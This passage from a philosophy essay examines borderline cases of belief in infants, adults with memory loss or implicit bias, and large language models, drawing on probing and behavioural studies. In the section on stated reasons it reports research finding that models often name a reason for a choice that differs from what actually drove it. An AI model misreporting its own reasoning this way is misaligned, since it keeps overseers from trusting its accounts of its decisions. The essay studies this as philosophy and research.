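Munakata later applied the same approach to the A-not-B error. Repeated success at A builds up a tendency to reach there, which we can give a strength of 5. Just after the experimenter hides the toy at B, the memory trace for B has a strength of 7, so an infant who can search at once will reach toward B. If she has to wait a few seconds, the trace might fade to 4, and she will reach toward A instead. This fits the finding that infants make the error less often when the delay is shorter.

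If this model is right, the five-month-old is a borderline case. We could know the strength of the trace at every moment, and everything it leads her to do, and still not know whether to say "she believes the toy is there". Some philosophers would add that that sentence is true to some degree, but the model doesn't require this.

The thresholds are sharp, but nothing in the model makes any one of them the point at which the infant starts to believe that the toy is there. She lifts the cloth when the trace reaches 6, but looking takes a weaker trace, and searching after a long wait takes one that started out stronger. Starzak and Newen's standard, that a belief can serve many different uses, doesn't single one out either, because the trace gains its uses one at a time.

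Low confidence that the toy is under the cloth wouldn't explain why the infant doesn't search. An adult who wanted the toy and thought there was a 30 per cent chance of finding it there would probably still look.

It can be unclear whether an infant has a particular belief even though she clearly has others. She might clearly believe that there is a toy in front of her when she can see it, while it is unclear whether she believes it is still there once it disappears. But if we trace her development back towards birth and then to the embryo, we eventually find no belief that she clearly holds, and somewhere along the way it becomes unclear whether she has any beliefs at all.

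### A child reaching for a teddy bear

Bar-On calls Davidson's position "continuity skepticism" because it implies that human thought could have no intelligible natural history. She wants to describe a stage that leads up to our kind of thought without already having all its features.

In what Davidson called pure triangulation, two creatures respond to an object and perhaps to each other's responses. In reflective triangulation, two speakers interpret each other's words and can notice that they disagree. Bar-On proposes a stage between these two kinds of triangulation, in which creatures communicate by *expressing* their states of mind.

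Her example is a little girl called Jenny, who sees a new teddy bear. Her face may light up, or she may gasp and reach for it. She may say "Uh!" or call out "Teddy!" as she stretches out her hand. Later, she may say "I want Teddy!" without reaching at all. All of these express her state of mind, and someone watching can see how excited she is, what she is excited about and what she is about to do.

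Animals can communicate in this way too. A dog that cowers in front of another dog shows how afraid it is and of whom. Bar-On calls such states *prepositional* attitudes, in contrast to propositional ones like beliefs. The dog is afraid *of* something, but its fear, unlike the belief that the big dog will bite, has no parts that correspond to the words of a sentence. Creatures that read each other's expressions may notice that another creature reacts to something differently than they do, which is a step towards recognising that one of them could be wrong.

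This partly supplies the missing vocabulary. But Bar-On also proposes that the content of a creature's thoughts can't exceed what it can communicate, and admits that she has no independent defence of this. The five-month-old seems to expect two toys, but it is hard to see how the infant could express that. Bar-On could reply that keeping track of the toys is a process like the one that keeps a cyclist upright, not a thought. That is plausible at five months but less so at 18 months, when a child who can say very little searches three containers in turn.

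Rakoczy admits that psychologists haven't solved the problem either. They speak of "proto-conceptual" abilities, where "proto-" means little more than "somehow but not fully like the real thing". But we can say that an infant keeps track of a toy well enough to look longer when it vanishes, but not well enough to reach for it. This describes an in-between state fairly precisely, and it meets Davidson's demand that we explain what we have in mind. The lack of a single word for the infant's state is no reason to think there is a gap in the facts.

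Even if Davidson is right that belief requires language, his argument does not establish when a child becomes a believer, because children learn language a few words at a time. Jenny's "Uh!" is probably not language and her "I want Teddy!" probably is, but it is hard to say whether her first "Teddy!", when she is still reaching for the bear, counts as language.

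## Adults who half believe something

An ordinary adult is as clear a case of a believer as there is. But even when we know everything relevant about an adult, it can be unclear whether she believes a particular thing. With the five-month-old and the hidden toy, we could attribute this to her immature mind, but that explanation hardly works for a thirty-year-old commuter or a philosophy professor. If unclear cases also occur among adults, an unclear case lower in the series isn't by itself a sign that we are nearing the point where systems no longer have beliefs.

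### Mrs T

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and President William McKinley's assassination in 1901 shocked her deeply. In old age she gradually lost her memory, although her reasoning still seemed sharp. A few weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was. When asked again what had happened to him, she was as sure as before that he was assassinated.

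Stich, who used her case to argue that a science of the mind should do without the concept of belief, thinks she clearly no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Years earlier, she clearly had. Her losses in between might have gone like this (the order and some of the steps are invented):

- **Who won the latest Senate race.** This has nothing to do with McKinley, and her belief about him is intact.
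- **How the Senate differs from the House, and how long a president serves.** She knows less about McKinley's job, but plenty of people who believe that he was assassinated know no more than she does.
- **That McKinley was a president.** He is now just a man she remembers hearing about. Still, someone could believe that a man was assassinated while wrongly thinking he led a trade union.
- **That McKinley is dead.** If someone told her that McKinley was coming to tea, she would put out another cup. But if they reminded her that he was assassinated, she could work out that he wasn't coming.
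- **That an assassinated person dies.** Now the reminder doesn't help. She can repeat the sentence, but she can't do much else with it.

The belief most plausibly disappears with one of the last two losses, because they break the connection between McKinley's assassination and his death. But either loss could happen gradually. She might make the connection slowly on Monday, miss it on Tuesday and make it again on Wednesday. How much each loss matters also depends on what she still remembers. If she had forgotten what "assassinated" meant but still remembered that a man shot McKinley and that the country held a funeral, we would be much less inclined to say that she had lost the belief.

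Mrs T is almost the reverse of Malcolm's dog, who acted as if the cat was in the oak but couldn't say so. By her last weeks, she had probably forgotten what the word "assassinated" meant, and so probably couldn't believe what a sentence containing it said. But people can forget a word's meaning gradually, just as children learn it gradually, so we can't use this to identify a moment when her belief ended.

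### Ben and Juliet

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who still understand what they say they believe but don't consistently act on it. In one example, Ben reads an email saying the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and he immediately realises he will have to go another way. The next morning he drives his usual route anyway, and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra travel time, and he persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

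Juliet, a white American philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She defends this view sincerely and well. But when she looks around a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

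Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He calls this an *in-between* case of believing. A short answer may still be good enough for a particular purpose. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, it is fair to say that she doesn't. To describe her accurately in general, we have to say how she reacts in different situations.

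### Dispositions of three kinds

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, and he sets out his version of the view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. If Ben fully believed that the bridge was closed, his pattern of dispositions would include three kinds:

- **Behavioural.** He would take the other route, leave home earlier, and tell a neighbour who asked that the bridge was closed.
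- **Phenomenal, or to do with conscious experience.** He would feel surprised if he saw traffic coming across the bridge.
- **Cognitive, or to do with inference and other changes of mind.** He would conclude that he was going to pass the dry cleaner's.

People have these dispositions only if other things are equal. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who inspired the view, noted that someone who believes the ice is thin will tend to warn other skaters. If he fails to warn them because he can't see them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in, he still believes the ice is thin. But if we could excuse every failure in this way, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

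Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain produces that pattern, but a creature with a very different brain and the same pattern would be just as extraverted. Traits also have in-between cases. He imagines Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Once we know when she tells the truth and when she doesn't, there is nothing more to discover about whether she is an honest person.

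The same goes for Juliet. Because the pattern for any belief has many parts, a person can have some of them and lack others. People who partly match the pattern can differ in which parts they have, so a single number often can't describe how close someone is to believing something. Cases range widely between a full match and no match, with no obvious boundary, and Schwitzgebel concludes that "believes" is vague. Since he includes conscious experience in the pattern, he also thinks that something with no experiences could be at best an in-between believer, though he proposes a separate notion, belief\*, that leaves experience out.

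Not every mismatch makes a borderline case. A man standing on a glass floor high above the ground may tremble, but Schwitzgebel agrees that he believes the floor will hold him, because only a few of his reactions deviate from the pattern and we can arguably excuse those. Juliet's deviations are much wider and include her judgements about how clever particular people are.

### Attempts to give Juliet a definite belief

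Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that in cases like this the person believes what she sincerely says. They tie belief to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the automatic and habitual responses that conflict with belief *aliefs*, so on her view Juliet believes in equality but has racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel answers that automatic responses also adjust to evidence. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon sets off in the right direction without thinking. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their considered view of race and intelligence if good evidence against it appeared.

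David Hunter takes the opposite view of at least some such cases. A smoker can want a cigarette and disown the desire, and Hunter thinks people can also disown a belief they still have. On this view, Juliet would believe in inequality. Schwitzgebel finds this more tempting, because Juliet's students need to know how she will treat them more than what she would say in a debate. But sincerely rejecting a claim is one way of failing to match the pattern for believing it.

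Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some of these cases a person's degree of belief changes with the situation. On this view, Juliet believes in equality during a debate but has much less confidence in it in front of a new class. But it is then hard to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither situation. She might also undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

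### What Juliet takes to be true

Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, denies that such cases are borderline. Like Gendler, Archer thinks the person believes what she says and also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with it. This removes the vagueness only if there is a clear difference between implicit attitudes and beliefs. Stammers (2017), criticising a related view, argues that there is no significant gap between the implicit attitudes that respond best to other information and the beliefs that respond worst. If so, the boundary Archer needs may be vague too.

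Archer's other argument doesn't depend on Juliet's case. A belief helps explain what a person does, but it is also what she takes to be true. Archer thinks this shows in how people decide what to believe and find out what they already believe. When Juliet asks herself whether the races are equally intelligent, she thinks about the research, not her own grading, and answers yes. If she said "I half believe it", she would sound as if she had doubts about the research, which she doesn't.

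This explains well why it would be odd for Juliet to call herself an in-between believer, but it does less to show that other people would be wrong to call her one. Schwitzgebel accepts that her judgement is wholehearted, but he doesn't think that is enough for belief. He admits that this is partly a dispute about words. He uses "belief" for the whole pattern mainly because he thinks that if having the right opinions were enough, people could too easily decide that they were free of prejudice. That is a practical reason to care about the whole pattern, but it gives us little reason to think that "belief" already refers to it.

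Mrs T is a harder case for Archer. She had no doubt about what had happened to McKinley. If whether she believed it depends on what she took to be true, one answer is that she believed it to the end, which seems wrong. Another is that she could no longer take it to be true once she stopped understanding it. But she lost that understanding gradually, so the second answer doesn't remove the vagueness.

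### Stored beliefs

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a representationalist account on which the mind stores beliefs much as a computer stores information. A person can store a belief and fail to retrieve it, and they think this happens to Ben. Schwitzgebel partly agrees, because he says Ben *knows* all along that the bridge is closed. He takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief to be a tendency, and Ben has the capacity to remember the email even when he tends not to.

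Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store beliefs in separate groups, or fragments, which may contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On this account, a person like Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which she uses in speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief in another, which produces her unreflective reactions. If a case seems unclear, it is because the description leaves out what the person has stored and can retrieve.

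Schwitzgebel objects that "she believes both" is confusing until someone explains when Juliet acts like an egalitarian and when she doesn't, and that once we have the explanation, we know everything we wanted to know. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that "she believes both" also describes how her mind is organised. They have a point, provided that her mind is organised that way.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions can't by themselves explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and they think a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. In one of their examples, an experiment on sorting playing cards, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs are much faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although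 the cards are the same. If people represent their task in something like a sentence, the extra "non-"s explain the difference. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want an explanation of where those dispositions come from.

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel replies that something inside people must produce these patterns, just as something inside extraverts makes them outgoing. But we don't assume every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", and he thinks we have no more reason to define belief as a stored sentence.

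The card experiment is good evidence that representations help explain behaviour, but representationalists can have borderline cases too. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the surname, say Guericke, of a man he knew of in college. At first he could easily recall it. Later he could only pick it out from similar names, less and less reliably, until he forgot it completely. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say we need to find out whether he had lost the stored name or only his access to it. But they also say that access comes in degrees, since a representation can be easier or harder to retrieve and available to more or fewer parts of the mind. If a belief has to be available when it is relevant, there may be no exact point at which the name stopped being available enough.

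They could avoid this by treating everything stored in memory as a belief, however hard it is to retrieve. This might not give a sharp boundary either, because storage itself could be gradual, like the infant's memory trace of the hidden toy. They would also have to ascribe some very odd beliefs. Schwitzgebel reports that, according to Mandelbaum, if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will believe it even after rejecting it as obviously false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that any serious version of their view "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". They may be right about how memory works, but this boundary would not be one for belief in the ordinary sense.

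### Being unsure

In *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, Keefe (2026) says she is more confident that London is in England than that Bern is in Switzerland, but believes both. Someone about to toss a fair coin is 50 per cent confident that it will land heads, but she clearly doesn't believe that it will, and her state of mind isn't a borderline case of belief.

Uncertainty can still produce borderline cases. If believing something requires enough confidence in it, there may be no exact threshold. Roger Clarke and Dylan Dodd avoid this problem by requiring complete confidence. One argument for their view is that any lower threshold looks arbitrary. Another is that you may not believe your lottery ticket will lose, no matter how many tickets there are and how confident that makes you.

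Keefe objects that we would then have almost no beliefs, because we are rarely completely certain of anything. Clarke replies that people can be completely confident in a given context, because they ignore remote possibilities such as an elaborate conspiracy about where Bern is. But Keefe points out that it is often vague whether someone is ignoring a possibility or implicitly taking it into account, so Clarke's view doesn't get rid of the vagueness.

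Keefe's own view requires her to give up the principle that it is always rational to believe what follows from one's beliefs taken together. Suppose an author is 99 per cent confident of each of the 300 claims in her book, and that the claims are independent. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She can reasonably believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false. Giving up the principle seems acceptable, since careful authors really do think like this.

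Keefe doesn't think that confidence is all that matters. Whether some grains of sand form a heap depends on how they are arranged as well as on how many there are, and whether someone believes something can likewise depend on several things. She mentions gradual forgetting and implicit bias as possible examples. Confidence and conflicting dispositions can vary separately, as these cases show:

| Person and claim | How sure she or he is | Do the dispositions conflict? | Is it a belief? |
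|---|---|---|---|
| Keefe: Bern is in Switzerland | Very, but not completely | No | Yes |
| Someone tossing a coin: it will land heads | 50 per cent | No | No |
| Someone fairly confident that the bank is open on Saturday | Perhaps just sure enough | No | Borderline |
| The man on the glass floor: it will hold him | Sure | Slightly | Yes |
| Juliet: the races are equally intelligent | Sure, when she thinks about it | Widely | Borderline, according to Schwitzgebel |
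| Mrs T, partway through her decline: McKinley was assassinated | Sure | Not much, but many are missing | Borderline |

A person's confidence can fall by tiny steps, so someone could run a sorites argument from a clear case of belief to a clear case of not believing. Keefe thinks this does not show that there are no beliefs, just as a similar argument about height does not show that nobody is tall.

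## Large language models

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, developers give the network the start of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and adjust its parameters slightly so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next in the passage. In fine-tuning, people rate the network's answers, and developers adjust the parameters further to make highly rated answers more likely. When someone types a prompt into the finished model, the software picks a word that the network rates as likely to come next, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. Each new conversation starts with the network in the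 same state.

If a model produces the sentence "I believe that Paris is in France", that alone is weak evidence of a belief, because its training text is full of sentences like that and it can easily produce one. Similarly, Mrs T could still say that McKinley was assassinated long after she had stopped understanding what that meant.

### Which system would be the believer

Asking whether a language model has beliefs is less clear than asking whether a dog does, because the question could be about at least three things: the network, the character it presents, or the running conversation.

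The same network may serve thousands of conversations at once. In one it writes as a science teacher, and in another as a flat-earther, because a user has asked it to play one. If the network is the believer, it seems to believe both that the earth is round and that it is flat. If each character is a believer, the contradiction goes away, but then anyone can create a new believer by typing a sentence. A compromise is to treat the conversation as the believer, meaning the network together with the text it is working from.

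Smolin and Wilder (2026) make part of this question measurable in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about cases, such as how likely a player in a game is to be the villain. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, which differed because software picks the words partly at random, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So one conversation might settle on about 70 per cent and another on about 40, although the network and the evidence were the same.

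The best candidate for having a belief may therefore depend on the belief. Every conversation gets the information that Paris is in France from the network, so it makes sense to attribute that belief to the network, if anything has it. A suspicion that arises partway through a piece of reasoning belongs more naturally to the conversation where it arose.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied what happens when a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is, and they trace this to two separable mechanisms in the network. A network can therefore produce text that fits a belief while keeping that belief separate from its information about the world. If it does the same when playing a flat-earther,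 it no more believes that the earth is flat than an actor playing the same part does.

The comparison with an actor is limited, though, because an actor still has opinions of their own after they stop playing Hamlet. The helpful assistant that most users meet is arguably a character too, produced by fine-tuning, and it isn't obvious that the network has opinions of its own when it isn't playing a character.

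### Four conditions on an internal state

Economists find out what a person thinks is likely by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can't pay a language model, and that it probably wouldn't care about money if we could. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

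The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that receives only the network's internal activity, not the sentence, and is meant to detect whether the model takes the sentence to be true. A probe can easily detect something else instead, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a state must meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

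**Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about things we would expect the model to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs so well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe of the small model Llama-3-8B by Bürger and colleagues passes this test, sorting clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy. An earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked good at first, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

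This could happen if the probe actually detects whether the words in a sentence usually go together. It would then give "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" nearly the same score. If it is right about 80 per cent of the plain sentences, it will be right about only 20 per cent of the negated ones, for an average of 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

**Coherence** requires the model's state to be consistent across related sentences. The state should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should not mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as very likely. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence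 isn't enough by itself, because properties other than truth are coherent too. For example, what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as what is true.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. For example, a probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a partial failure of uniformity, because the pattern that separated true from false statements differed even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

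Uniformity is the hardest condition on belief to defend. If someone's brain stored what she knows about faces differently from what she knows about numbers, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They say that a model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, and that uniformity matters because it makes the state useful to researchers.

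The model should use the state when it produces text. Suppose researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was using the state. If its advice stays the same, the probe may have found information that is present in the network but doesn't affect its output.

### How models do on these conditions

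Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. They trained probes on the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer, and also on single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The results differ by condition:

- Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, so they did well on accuracy.
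- Pushing the internal activity along the direction found by a probe reliably changed what the models did next, which is evidence of use.
- Coherence was only moderate.
- Probes trained on varied material found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, so uniformity was better than Marks and Tegmark's result had suggested.

Mendozza and Søgaard find the results for single attention heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that the models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which, roughly, a state is a belief if it functions as one.

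Other studies partly support this. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a consistent direction for truth appears only in capable models, and probes trained on simple statements also work on logically more complex ones and on short questions and answers. But the study leaves open whether the models use this information and whether truth is exactly what the probes detect.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives better evidence of use. Yang and Jia could change whether a model retracted a wrong answer by changing the internal state that marks the answer as correct or incorrect. That state often disagreed with what the model said when asked directly. For example, a model might name a novelist born in Cork when asked for one born in Dublin and let the answer stand, even though it says Cork when asked where she was born.

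The state functions as a belief at that moment, but it doesn't match the information stored in the network. We could say that the model forgot for a moment, as Ben forgot that his bridge was closed, but Ben's lapse was an exception to an otherwise fairly clear pattern.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment suggests that researchers can learn quite a lot from behaviour. They tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different prompts.

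The models performed three tasks, each with 500 cases. In the medical task, they received survey data about a patient and had to decide whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second task, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolf is, and had to make decisions such as whether to vote a player out. In the third, they read descriptions of two versions of a social science experiment and had to predict which would produce the higher average result.

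Each model answered 16 prompts for every case: one for a numerical probability, two for a judgement on a five-point scale, and 13 for a decision. Smolin and Wilder estimated the model's degree of belief from some of the answers and used that estimate to predict the others.

Their formula for decisions is simple. If *z* is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, then

odds of acting = *k* × (*z* / (1 − *z*))ᵇ

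where *k* and *b* are estimated from the model's earlier answers. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.8 that a player is the werewolf, which means odds of 4 to 1, and that *k* is 1. If *b* is 2, the odds that it votes the player out are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If *b* is 0.5, they are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. A large *b* means that the belief nearly settles the decision, and a small one means that the model often acts against it.

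Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions did much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them.

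A model's stated probability also predicted the rest of its behaviour well. For the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Some of the prompts put the same choice in three ways. One was an instruction to act if the probability was above one third. Another stated that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that would win two units or lose one. If *p* is the probability, both the costs and the bet favour acting when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one third, so a model that follows its instructions should treat all three alike. Weaker models often bet only at higher levels of confidence, but this inconsistency had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder used to illustrate it.

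A spreadsheet could do very well on the medical task just by calculating a patient's risk and comparing it with 13 different cut-offs, and nobody would call it a believer for that. But it couldn't handle a game of Werewolf. In contrast, when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula for the most capable models to two of the tasks, it still predicted well on the third. Bennett's unity condition requires this sort of variety. The models also used the same estimate for different aims, as Starzak and Newen require, although the aims came from the prompt.

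Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. That seems right, but a sceptic who accepts the results can't argue that models are too incoherent to have beliefs, at least not the best models on questions like these.

### Stated reasons and the reasons that matter

A model may make consistent choices and still give the wrong reasons for them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this by giving models pairs of options. In one set, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Other sets used government policies and software. Neither option in a pair was better on every attribute. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

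Freedman and Toni used the models' choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2, safety 1.0, durability 0.4 and adherence 0.3. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, two levels better on durability, and equal on adherence. The total is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.0 in favour of A, so the formula predicts that the model will choose A, mainly because of efficacy. If the model chooses A but its output gives durability as the main reason, that reason conflicts with the estimated weights even though they predicted the choice correctly.

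The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without reasoning before answering. Overall, the predicted choice was right 80.4 per cent of the time, but the stated reason matched the predicted one only 61.0 per cent of the time. The match rate for reasons varied a lot. It was 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policies, and 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software.

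Some of these mismatches are minor, such as naming the wrong attribute when efficacy and safety contribute almost equally to a choice. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the stated reason disagreed with the estimated one 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models gave it as their reason in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

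In 314 cases where the two reasons disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute and asked again. The choice changed in 59.2 per cent of cases when they removed the attribute the formula had picked out, but in only 36.0 per cent when they removed the one the model had named. So the mismatches aren't just noise in the estimates, and the formula was often a better guide to what had driven the choice than the model's stated reason.

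Freedman and Toni call this a weak kind of "superficial belief", limited to the decision at hand. The weights look at least as much like desires as beliefs, since they reflect how much the model's choices favour safety over efficacy, not what it takes to be true. The model's false claim is about itself. Juliet can be wrong about how she treats her students and still have many beliefs about them, so a model's mistakes about its reasons are not good evidence that it lacks beliefs about anything else.

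### Belief*, or belief without experience

Schwitzgebel counts a system with no conscious experiences as at best an in-between believer, but he thinks people will need a way to talk about what models and robots "know", whatever they decide about consciousness. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which requires the right behaviour and inferences but no conscious experience.

Take the claim that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Roughly, a language model has the belief\* that this is so if:

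- it consistently says so when asked;
- it often says so, or something that fits it, when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the claim, denies what obviously follows from it, or says that it doesn't know;
- it combines the claim with its other beliefs\* to draw obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it gets new evidence against the claim.

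Schwitzgebel tried this question on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. In one answer, the model first said that the element was iron, with atomic number 27. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it got the answer right or wrong without contradicting itself. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. He concluded that these models did not have beliefs\* on such matters, but he thought they did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

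Those models are now old, and the later evidence is mixed. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models gave answers that fitted together well across 16 prompts. But *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that a model can answer a question correctly every time, then stop doing so after mild interference from the surrounding text. The study suggests checking whether the model also gets neighbouring facts right. Where it did, its answers held up better, and a training method based on this idea made its knowledge of obscure facts about 30 per cent less brittle.

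This fits Schwitzgebel's conditions well. Asking a model the same question ten times tests only the first condition. If the model also uses the answer elsewhere and draws the right conclusions from it, it meets more of the conditions and seems more likely to meet the last one too.

He doesn't think there is a precise point at which a model's beliefs\* give way to what he calls "wobbly responding". We can say that a model believes\* something if that is close enough for our purposes. He thinks talking this way about robots will soon seem completely natural. If a nursing robot put the pills in a drawer yesterday and someone has since moved them, we will say it thinks they are still there, because that explains why it goes to the drawer. Eventually, people may drop the asterisk.

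That prediction about how people will talk is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether current models have beliefs. If "belief" comes to mean what "belief\*" means now, more sentences of the form "the robot believes..." will be true without any change in the robots.

### From representing to wanting

Levinstein also wrote *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open the separate question of whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

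Their main example of representation is a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Memorisation doesn't explain this well, because there are far too many possible games to memorise. In another test, the researchers left all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network played those games as well as the others.

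Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could keep track of the truth even if it only predicts the next word. They say the common objection that it couldn't confuses what training rewards with how a system meets the goal. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth often helped them survive. Similarly, the best way to predict the next word of a physics textbook may be to represent some physics.

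Another objection is that a model trained only on text has never seen a cat. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text affects the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to its internal states. They also point out that many newer models take in images too. This is a fair answer to the claim that models can't represent cats at all, but a model's connection to any particular cat is still not much like the dog's.

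The question about action is harder. If beliefs and desires together guide what a system does, a system without desires would be a strange sort of believer. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models' behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but they don't find the evidence decisive. For them, the answer depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Herrmann and Levinstein need less for their purposes, because they think true beliefs could explain a model's success even if it had no desires.

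Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in "AI Wellbeing", which considers *language agents*, systems that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Such an agent records its observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences and consults them when deciding what to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents already have beliefs according to several leading theories. For example, an agent might record that a party starts at five and that it wants to go, then set off at half past four. A representationalist can attribute beliefs to it because of the stored sentences, a dispositionalist because of what it is disposed to do, and an interpretationist because the attribution explains its behaviour well.

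A stored sentence does nothing until the network reads it and responds sensibly. If we doubted that the network understood "the party starts at five", writing the sentence down wouldn't remove the doubt. But the memory does let the agent act tomorrow on what it recorded today, which an ordinary conversation doesn't.

### When the context changes the answer

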